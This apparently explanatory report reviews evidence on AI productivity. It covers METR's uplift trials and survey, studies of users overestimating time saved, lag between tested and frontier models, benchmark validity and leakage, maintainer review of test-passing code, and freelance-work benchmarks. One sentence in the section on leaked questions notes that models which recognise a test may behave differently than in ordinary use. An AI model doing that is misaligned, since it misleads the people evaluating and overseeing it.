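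METR shows that the value gain lies between two speed gains. The lower one compares how long the old mix of work takes with and without AI, and the upper one does the same for the new mix. For the engineer in the example, these are 1.33 and 1.5. The result holds for someone who divides their time in the most valuable way and knows which tasks AI makes faster. If the developers in the 2025 trial are typical, people often don't know which tasks those are. Someone who shifts time to work that AI only seems to speed up could get a value gain below both speed gains.

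### What technical workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. On three different questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI. The gain in speed was larger than the gain in value, as the engineer's example would lead us to expect.

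METR asked people how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed twice as long should have produced about half as much, but many answers did not match in this way. People may not have a stable figure in mind, in which case the wording of a question can strongly influence their answers.

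METR had reason to doubt the largest claims. Seven respondents put the value gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR looked at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have corrected for a bias they knew about, they may have overcorrected for it, or their work may offer fewer chances to use AI well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people can learn from a published result to make better estimates, even when their own experience does not teach them to.

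Respondents also estimated their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong. But they were recalling a tool from a year earlier and may have remembered it as more useful than it was.

### Mistaking ease for speed

The 2025 trial could not show why developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Laboratory studies use much smaller tasks, but they can measure effort as well as time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies, with 2,691 people in total. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a short thank-you message. The AI was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

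In one of the studies, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take them with and without AI, and 1,001 people did the tasks either with AI or without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were nearly right about how long they would take without AI, but with AI they took twice as long as they had predicted. The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier half of the tasks people took ten seconds longer with AI. Just writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds.

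These tasks are trivial, and people don't buy AI for tasks like adding two numbers. The researchers also required everyone in the AI group to send at least one prompt, so the times include uses that a sensible person would skip. But some people use AI on easy tasks even when they don't have to. In another of the studies, participants could choose whether to use AI, and they used it on 38% of the easier tasks, nearly twice the 20% that a separate group had predicted.

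The predictions and the measured times also came mostly from different people, because anyone who had just done a task would do it faster the second time. So the experiment shows that people, on average, expect too much help from AI before they start a task. Unlike METR's trial, it does not show whether someone who has just finished a task misremembers how much AI helped.

AI did make the work feel easier, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people, in which AI lowered reported effort across the tasks but significantly shortened only three of the 24. Effort and time were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.26), so anyone who judges speed by how hard a task feels would overrate how much time AI saves. On one logic problem, people expected AI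 to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by almost two because the chatbot's long answer was hard to follow.

Making work easier is useful even when it saves no time. A programmer who finishes just as late but less tired may do better work the next day or stay in the job longer. But an employer who hears that the work went faster will plan for time savings that don't exist.

### Does using AI correct the error?

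The last of Yu's three studies tested whether experience helps. The researchers randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it generally was for such easy tasks.

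Using AI therefore made people's beliefs about it slightly less accurate, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This may be because people who did two tasks with AI learned how long the tasks took with it, but learned nothing new about how long they would have taken without it. The researchers measured the effect within minutes, so it is unknown whether it lasts. In the experiment with 1,237 people, those who used AI more often in daily life were no better or worse at predicting how much time it would save.

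People can misjudge the quality of AI-assisted work as well as its speed. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A further study with 452 people gave the same results.

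People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. People can't learn how often they accept a wrong answer from technical knowledge of how AI works. METR's staff gave modest estimates, but they had read about a measured error in estimates very like their own.

People also overrate themselves on logic tests without AI, so AI does not account for all of the four-point error. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, but Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that weak and strong performers both get a polished answer from AI and judge themselves by its polish. That fits the result, but Koch offers it as a model for others to test. The participants were estimating their scores, not how much AI had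 improved them, so they could have overrated their scores and still underrated AI's help.

### Costs that the user does not see

A user who doesn't notice a mistake saves the time it would have taken to fix it, at least for now. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out the consequences in a simple model. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and suppose a worker believes that the AI makes errors *m* times less often than it does. Compared with someone who checks the right amount, this worker loses

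*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes, once the later cost of the missed errors is included.

If finding an error takes ten minutes on average and the worker thinks errors are a third as common as they are, they spend 11 minutes less on checking (10 × ln 3). The extra errors they miss take up 20 minutes later (10 × 2). They lose nine minutes overall, but timing them only at their desk would show a saving of 11. Short trials that stop timing when someone hands in the work will also leave out that later time. METR's 2025 trial was better in this respect because it included the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed their code.

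The measurement did not include the reviewing colleague's time, which matters across whole companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer at such a firm could correctly report working faster while someone else spent extra time reviewing or revising the code.

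The review *Vibe Coding* cites a similar pattern in data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. These growth rates do not show that the teams were worse off overall. If reviewing took 5% of a team's time and doubled, it would take only another 5%, which a large gain in coding could easily offset.

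### Trials without a no-AI group

METR wrote in its survey report that it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had asked people how much AI helped them and also measured how much it helped those same people. The best-known evidence that users overestimate AI on real work therefore comes from 16 people using models that are now well out of date.

Some newer trials measure speed. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three standard design tasks, with or without a tool that turns written instructions into prototypes. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and managers gained more than designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. The result could also be misleading if the tool affected who gave up, since it only counts people who finished.

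METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem that ruined the follow-up by letting everyone use AI on a task METR chose, so nobody had to work by hand or could hold back a favourite task. In this pilot, METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and cannot show how much time either model saves compared with no AI. But on that task, a user who had judged Opus 4.6's speed perfectly and assumed Fable 5 was the same would have been wrong by a factor of nearly two.

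## How old and how weak are the AI systems that papers test?

Someone who reads every new study of AI can have as outdated a view of it as someone who last tried a free chatbot a year ago. Researchers often test a model that is already old or weak, and months pass before a journal publishes the results. By then, the model may be several versions behind the one daily users are using.

### One paper, from experiment to policy

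Suppose a hospital team wants to know whether AI can diagnose patients from written case notes. In early March 2025, the team tests GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, because it is cheap. The team uses one-line prompts and gives the model no access to web search. GPT-4o mini is also not a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. It gets many of the cases wrong.

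A journal publishes the paper in January 2026. The methods section names the model, but the abstract concludes that "large language models" cannot diagnose reliably, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at diagnosis". In July 2026 a civil servant drafting advice for hospitals reads the abstract and cites it as evidence of what AI can do.

Gringras and Salahshoor use a similar hypothetical paper in *Frontier Lag*. They think its researchers reported their findings reasonably, and that a doctor who believes the abstract is being reasonable too. But the doctor doesn't learn that the researchers tested only one cheap model, without reasoning or tools.

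### What ten points means

To say how far behind that model was, we need a common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Models have taken different sets of these tests, so Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using the tests that models have in common. An exam board could compare pupils who sat different papers in much the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

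1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, so only differences between models are meaningful.

Ten points on Epoch AI's index is a little less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the best public score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that pace, ten points takes about nine months. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. By that ratio, a ten-point gain would mean tasks about four times as long.

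The same ten points can matter a lot on one task and hardly at all on another. If *a* is 0.2 and a weaker model scores 50% on a benchmark, a model ten points better would score 88%. On a benchmark where the weaker model already scores 98%, the better one would score nearly 100%.

On this scale, the hospital team's model fell behind as follows.

| Date | Event | Best-scoring public model | Its lead over GPT-4o mini |
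|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The team runs its test | o1 | 15.8 points |
| January 2026 | The journal publishes | GPT-5.2 Pro | 28.2 points |
| July 2026 | The civil servant cites the paper | Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 points |

Using the full GPT-4o instead of the mini version would have closed only 2.5 points of the gap in March 2025. Most of the rest was the lead that o1, a reasoning model, had over GPT-4o. The table also leaves out the effect of the team's one-line prompts and lack of tools, because the index uses each model's best result on each benchmark.

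A single number has drawbacks, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index can combine so many benchmarks only because its scale is not tied to anything outside them, which makes the index harder to interpret. Epoch AI also warns that specialised models may score low despite being very good in their own field, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Even a sound index would not show how well test scores predict performance in ordinary use.

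### The audit of 18,574 papers

To find out how common such papers are, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research database for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to sort the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or education. If a paper tested several models, they generally counted the one with the highest index score, which favors the paper. They then compared that model with the frontier, the best-scoring model publicly available on the day of the test.

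The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* found a median gap of 10.45 points between the tested model and the frontier model, among the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. About 17% of those papers tested the frontier model itself. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year on average, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. This is probably because GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed close to the frontier until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. GPT-4 was the most common model in papers until the autumn of 2025. Researchers may have kept changing models at the same pace while the frontier advanced faster.

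### How much depends on guesswork

Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available to the audit gave the date of the test. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication, and the size of the gap depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap on the day of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points |
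| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 270 days | 7.74 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

The last figure is probably too low. For 5,359 papers, a one-year delay would date the test before the model's release, so the audit used the release date instead, when the model was closest to the frontier.

The median paper was roughly 15 points behind the frontier on the day it came out, or about a year of progress at the recent pace, regardless of when the test took place. If the test took place earlier than assumed, more of that gap is due to the time researchers took to publish and less to their choice of model. The rows cover slightly different papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn against subtracting one from another to measure the effect of peer review.

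In the 746 papers that stated their test date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Those dates are more reliable, but the papers are not typical. Only 5% of coding papers gave a date, compared with 28% of medical papers, and researchers who record the date may also choose more carefully which model to test. The true gap on test day could be well below 10.45 points, but 3.52 is not a safe estimate for the other papers.

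Some papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT". The audit treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in papers published much later. If all of these papers had used the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. That figure is too low because it assumes that every team paid for the top version. But the audit's assumption makes the tested models look weaker than they were. The full text of 189 of these papers named the model, which was closer to the frontier than the assumed one in 119 cases and never further from it. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version gives a median of 7.49 points.

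In all these versions of the result, papers tend to test models behind the frontier. The typical lag at the time of testing is a few weeks or a year, depending on the version.

### Counting the days

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) used a simpler measure that needs no test date, the number of days from the release of the newest model tested to the day the work appeared. For 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, the median was 281 days. It was 395 for the 25 journal articles and 56 for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

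These figures do not show how common old models are in research as a whole, because Iacono chose the 40 records to cover a wide variety of work and had no fixed search procedure. Iacono also coded them alone. Papers posted quickly did not always test new models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

In a much larger count of medical studies, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average time from a model's release to a study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. The most rigorous studies tended to test the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints.

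Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model, not the length of trials, because it disappeared among studies of model families that were still receiving updates. This argument is weak because slow trials are more likely to end up with a discontinued model, so limiting the comparison to current families removes many of them. The method also assumes that each study tested the newest version of its model family available at publication, even if it used an earlier one, which hides some of the delay. The comparison included only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it cannot rule out an effect of trial length.

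### Settings and sweeping conclusions

A paper can name a recent model and still leave readers unsure what it tested. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant came out twelve days apart in 2026 and score 158.7 and 143.6 on the index, a larger difference than the audit's median gap. *Frontier Lag* found that among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts stated whether the models had any. Researchers who do not mention a setting may still have used it, so these figures show poor reporting but are only weak evidence of how often researchers got less out of a model than they could have.

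Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much poor elicitation might lower a model's score on a benchmark of real software bugs. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and fewer tools, to reach 9.9%. The effects of six downgrades are estimates, and the three based on results from the benchmark also involve a switch to an older model, so the total drop is not a measured effect of poor elicitation.

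An estimated 52.5% of abstracts in the audit draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds that an abstract does so rise by about 23% with each year of publication. Some of these conclusions may be justified, since a team that tested ten leading models has better grounds for generalising than one that tested only GPT-4o mini, but the audit counts both in the same way.

The audit found no clear sign that critics of AI pick weak models to make it look bad. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Negative papers did test models further from the frontier among journal articles and among papers from 2024, but those were two of 14 versions of the test.

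### Which conclusions survive a better model?

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the experiments, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Evidence that AI can do a task usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. If a model from 2024 could summarise a contract, a better model from 2026 probably can too, but a 2024 model's failure is weak evidence that a 2026 model would fail. Old papers therefore tend to make readers underrate what AI can do, even when researchers report successes and failures equally honestly. OpenAI's reported scores on the software-bug benchmark rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test set-up also changed.

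Iacono suggests sorting claims by how quickly a new model could make them out of date. Nobody has yet tested the scheme.

| Type of claim | How quickly it is likely to date |
|---|---|
| What AI can do, or which model is best | Quickly |
| How a product behaves, such as what it refuses or costs | Quickly, if the product changes |
| What kinds of mistake AI makes, and why | It varies, and the pattern may outlast the score |
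| How AI affects people's trust, learning or work | Often slowly |

Some failures persist in newer models. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested a model's diary-like entries about a real person's life by checking them against records. It then repeated a 2025 test on the same 60 days with two models from 2026, and the new entries failed the check on every day, with no improvement on the originals. The models received a prompt, some example entries and a quotation for each day, but no record of what had happened. Greater capability can't supply that missing information, so a more capable model could do better only by declining to make something up.

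Other results change when researchers update the models. *CARE-MH* (2026) reports attempts to reproduce tests of mental-health chatbots, in which newer or substitute chatbots often produced very different results. One of these tests also used language models to score the answers. When the researchers replaced them with newer models, nearly all the scores shifted substantially, even though the answers were the same.

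A single study can contain both kinds of conclusion. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a dispute over an Oxford study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The journalist Kevin Roose objected that participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2, which is about 24 points above GPT-4o on the index. That is a good reason not to apply the study's error rate to GPT-5.2. It is less damaging to the finding that people leave out things an adviser needs to know, although a newer model might be better at asking for them, which only a new trial could show.

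### Why researchers use older models

Checking an earlier result requires the same model, which is often difficult to get because developers retire models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it names could no longer be queried in August 2026. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) revisits a study that relied on three versions of GPT due for shutdown in 2026. It repeats the original work and also tests other model families to see whether the findings were peculiar to GPT.

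Reproducibility is a better reason to test open models, whose files researchers can keep, than to test old ones. If a developer withdraws a closed model soon after a paper tests it, the paper is out of date and nobody can repeat its experiments.

Changing models also takes time and money. Answering just two of the research questions in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) took more than 3,000 requests to two models, and the work with one of them had to be finished before Anthropic retired it. Researchers who use a model as a tool, for instance to classify documents, have to check that its successor gives comparable results. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked such use of 62 models. Use of models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, and use of models from 2023 after about a year and a half. The newer models have had less time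 to reach a late peak, so the true change may be smaller, but teams do seem to have to change models more often than they used to. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders should pay for access to the best models, since groups without that money may be left with free or cheap ones.

A weaker model can also be the right one to test. Most ChatGPT users have the free version, so a study of the advice the public gets should test that version. The study would mislead only if its abstract presented the result as the limit of what AI can do.

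The law professor Julia Powles defends slow, independent research for a different reason. She told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies that build the systems. Giving up peer review to keep pace with new models would make the public more dependent on those companies' own accounts.

### What papers should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Journals would reject a paper without review if it left out any of three items: the exact model version, whether the claim is about frontier models or more ordinary ones, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to most papers. A separate specification for the same checklist instead requires the version and the date of the test, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date should be compulsory, because missing dates are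 the main reason the size of the gap cannot be determined from their own audit.

Iacono also proposes that when a journal accepts a paper, the researchers add a note listing the relevant models released since the test. If a claim is important and likely to date quickly, they would also rerun a small set of cases on a newer model and publish the result alongside the original. Suppose the old model diagnosed 60% of cases correctly and a new one gets 18 right out of 20 drawn at random. The new model's true rate is then probably between 70% and 97%. That is reason enough to stop quoting 60% as current, but the range is too wide to provide a precise replacement.

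Standards do not guarantee good reporting. CONSORT-AI, a standard for trials of AI in medicine, requires reports to state the AI's version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may give it in the full text. But the civil servant in the invented example read only the abstract. If it had named GPT-4o mini and given the date of the test, he would have known that the result was about a cheap model from 2024. He would still have needed a new test to find out whether the best model of July 2026 could diagnose patients.

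## Do test scores predict what happens in use?

Testing the newest model avoids outdated results, but the score can still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was one of Anthropic's best public models, and its scores on four tests of practical work ranged from 18% to 99%.

| Test | Work it covers | Fable 5.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Programming tasks in open-source projects | 99.1% |
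| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting | 68.6% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that clients had paid for | 17.9% |

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, publishes the programming and freelance scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports the score for banking, law and consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the score for Epoch AI's work.

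All four scores may be right, because the tests cover different work and count success differently. Hong and colleagues gave credit for each part of a task, while the Remote Labor Index gives none unless the whole project is at least as good as a professional's. Suppose a job has five requirements and a model meets each one 80% of the time. If its failures are independent, it meets all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). It would score 80% with partial credit and 33% without it, and a user who has to deliver the finished job will care about the 33%.

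In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models included the two that then led Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What a score stands for

A benchmark has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Paul Meehl and Lee Cronbach set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, because nobody can observe personality directly to check whether a personality test is right.

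GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, is meant to measure reasoning in several steps, but its scores do so only indirectly. The questions are word problems, and an answer counts as right if the final number matches the answer key. A model could therefore lose marks by misreading a question or making an arithmetic mistake, and gain them by having seen the question before.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a set answer, which works for a number or a multiple-choice question but not for a legal letter or a floor plan. Only 16% reported any measure of uncertainty or a statistical test, so readers often cannot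 tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

Thirty-one percent of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The rest may still have presented good tests, but they gave no direct evidence of how scores relate to ordinary work.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that results on those problems would not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

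The review left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and when two experts coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. It assessed how people had built and reported the benchmarks but did not measure how far any score was from performance in use, so a carelessly documented test may still predict that performance well.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by researchers at the European Commission, reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limitations of benchmarks. One complaint in this literature is that benchmarks usually test a model once and by itself, although people use models in conversation and alongside other software. The review can't show how common such problems are, because it included only publications mainly about what is wrong with benchmarks.

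*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to explain two standard checks on validity. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). Passing both checks is good evidence that the tests measure something in common, but little evidence of how often a model would succeed at an accountant's or an engineer's work. The tests could all share the same tidy wording, for example, in which case their scores would agree but still mislead readers about how well models do that work.

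### Leaked questions

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and that text may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Suppose a quarter of a test's questions have leaked in this way, and the model gets all of those right but would get only 60% right on questions it had never seen. If *c* is the leaked share and *p* is the true success rate, the score will be

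*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*,

which is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. A user whose tasks have never been on the internet will see the 60%.

Researchers can check for leaks by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. When they did this for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues conclude that leaks have probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. Leaks can happen without cheating, because developers can unknowingly collect forum posts and copied data sets that contain test questions.

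Keeping the questions secret helps only partly. Many developers want a good score on a well-known test, so they keep the methods that raise it and drop the ones that don't. Over the years, their methods come to suit that particular test. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching high-school students to the SAT.

Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than they do in ordinary use.

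### Code that passes the tests

Software is the easiest kind of work to score automatically, so its scores should come closest to real results. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the program, and the change counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In the real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) would also have to read the change and agree to merge it into the program.

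For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, why.

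METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this rejection of previously merged code, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Which figure is fairer depends on why the maintainers rejected those human changes. If they were inconsistent, it is 24. If they were applying stricter standards than the projects had when they merged the code, an agent working today would have to meet those standards too, and 35 would be closer to what its user would experience.

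Some of the rejected changes worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else in the program or did not fix the problem at all. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures moved from the most serious kind, code that did not pass the tests, to the mildest, code that passed but was badly written. Benchmark scores show this progress clearly, but a maintainer still has to send the badly written code back.

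METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than scores, by about ten points a year, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the review covered only three projects. More recent models might do better. Fable 5.1's 99.1% score on programming tasks doesn't mean a maintainer would accept 99.1% of its solutions, and the study doesn't show how many they would accept.

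In early 2025, agents could solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so outside analysts who relied on such scores had reason to expect large time savings. METR thinks the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising, since somebody had to revise working code to make it acceptable.

### A model that knows the answer and a user who doesn't get it

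In medicine, a test can measure a model's knowledge correctly and still fail to predict what its users will learn. The Oxford study of health advice that Kevin Roose criticised for its old models was a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read short medical scenarios from a set of ten and said what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

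| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better on either question than those who used whatever source they liked, though an analyst who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have expected them to do much better.

A model tested alone receives the whole scenario. A person using the model types what seems important, may leave out a detail that matters, and then has to recognise the right answer among several suggestions. Errors at each of these steps compound. Suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts and never when some are missing, that people supply all the facts 60% of the time, and that they pick out the right suggestion 60% of the time. They would get the right answer in 34%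 of cases (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6), even though nearly all of the model's medical knowledge was sound. The two 60% figures are invented, but the example shows that the overall result can be poor without any single step going badly wrong.

The trial may exaggerate the problem. Participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and a person with a real headache knows when it started and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The models were also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user left out. HiL-Bench, a test run by Scale Labs, measures whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. The best score in October 2026 was about 80%, which is encouraging but does not show that a model would ask a worried parent the right question.

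A repeat of the trial would need real people. The Oxford researchers also tried having a language model play the person who needs advice, but those conversations did not predict where real people would go wrong.

### Tests built from paid work

Tests can also get closer to use by starting from work that somebody bought. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs and the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected 550 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240. These include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

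The agent gets the client's written brief and files. Human reviewers compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best model at the time | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
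| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and companies choose which scores to announce. But even the October figure is more than eight times the score at launch. Anyone who formed a view of AI from the 2.5% and did not check again would be badly out of date within a year.

Better models probably account for most, but not all, of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous set-up for the July results, with limits of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, more than 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours per project. The new set-up also included a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back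 for revision. Many ordinary users would have none of these additional resources.

Small differences on the index mean little. Opus 5.5 scored 21.25% in October and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.83%, a difference of one project. With about 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is around six points either way. Even allowing for that margin, its score is far above any earlier model's.

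Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but the AI judge couldn't use the software well enough to check properly.

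The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, and METR's maintainers also mostly preferred the models that scored higher on the automatic tests. So automatic scores may be good enough to decide which of two models to buy, even when they greatly overstate how much of the work either could do.

The index results are also a reason not to extend findings from programming to other work. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the freelance projects, though, success did not fall as the work got longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

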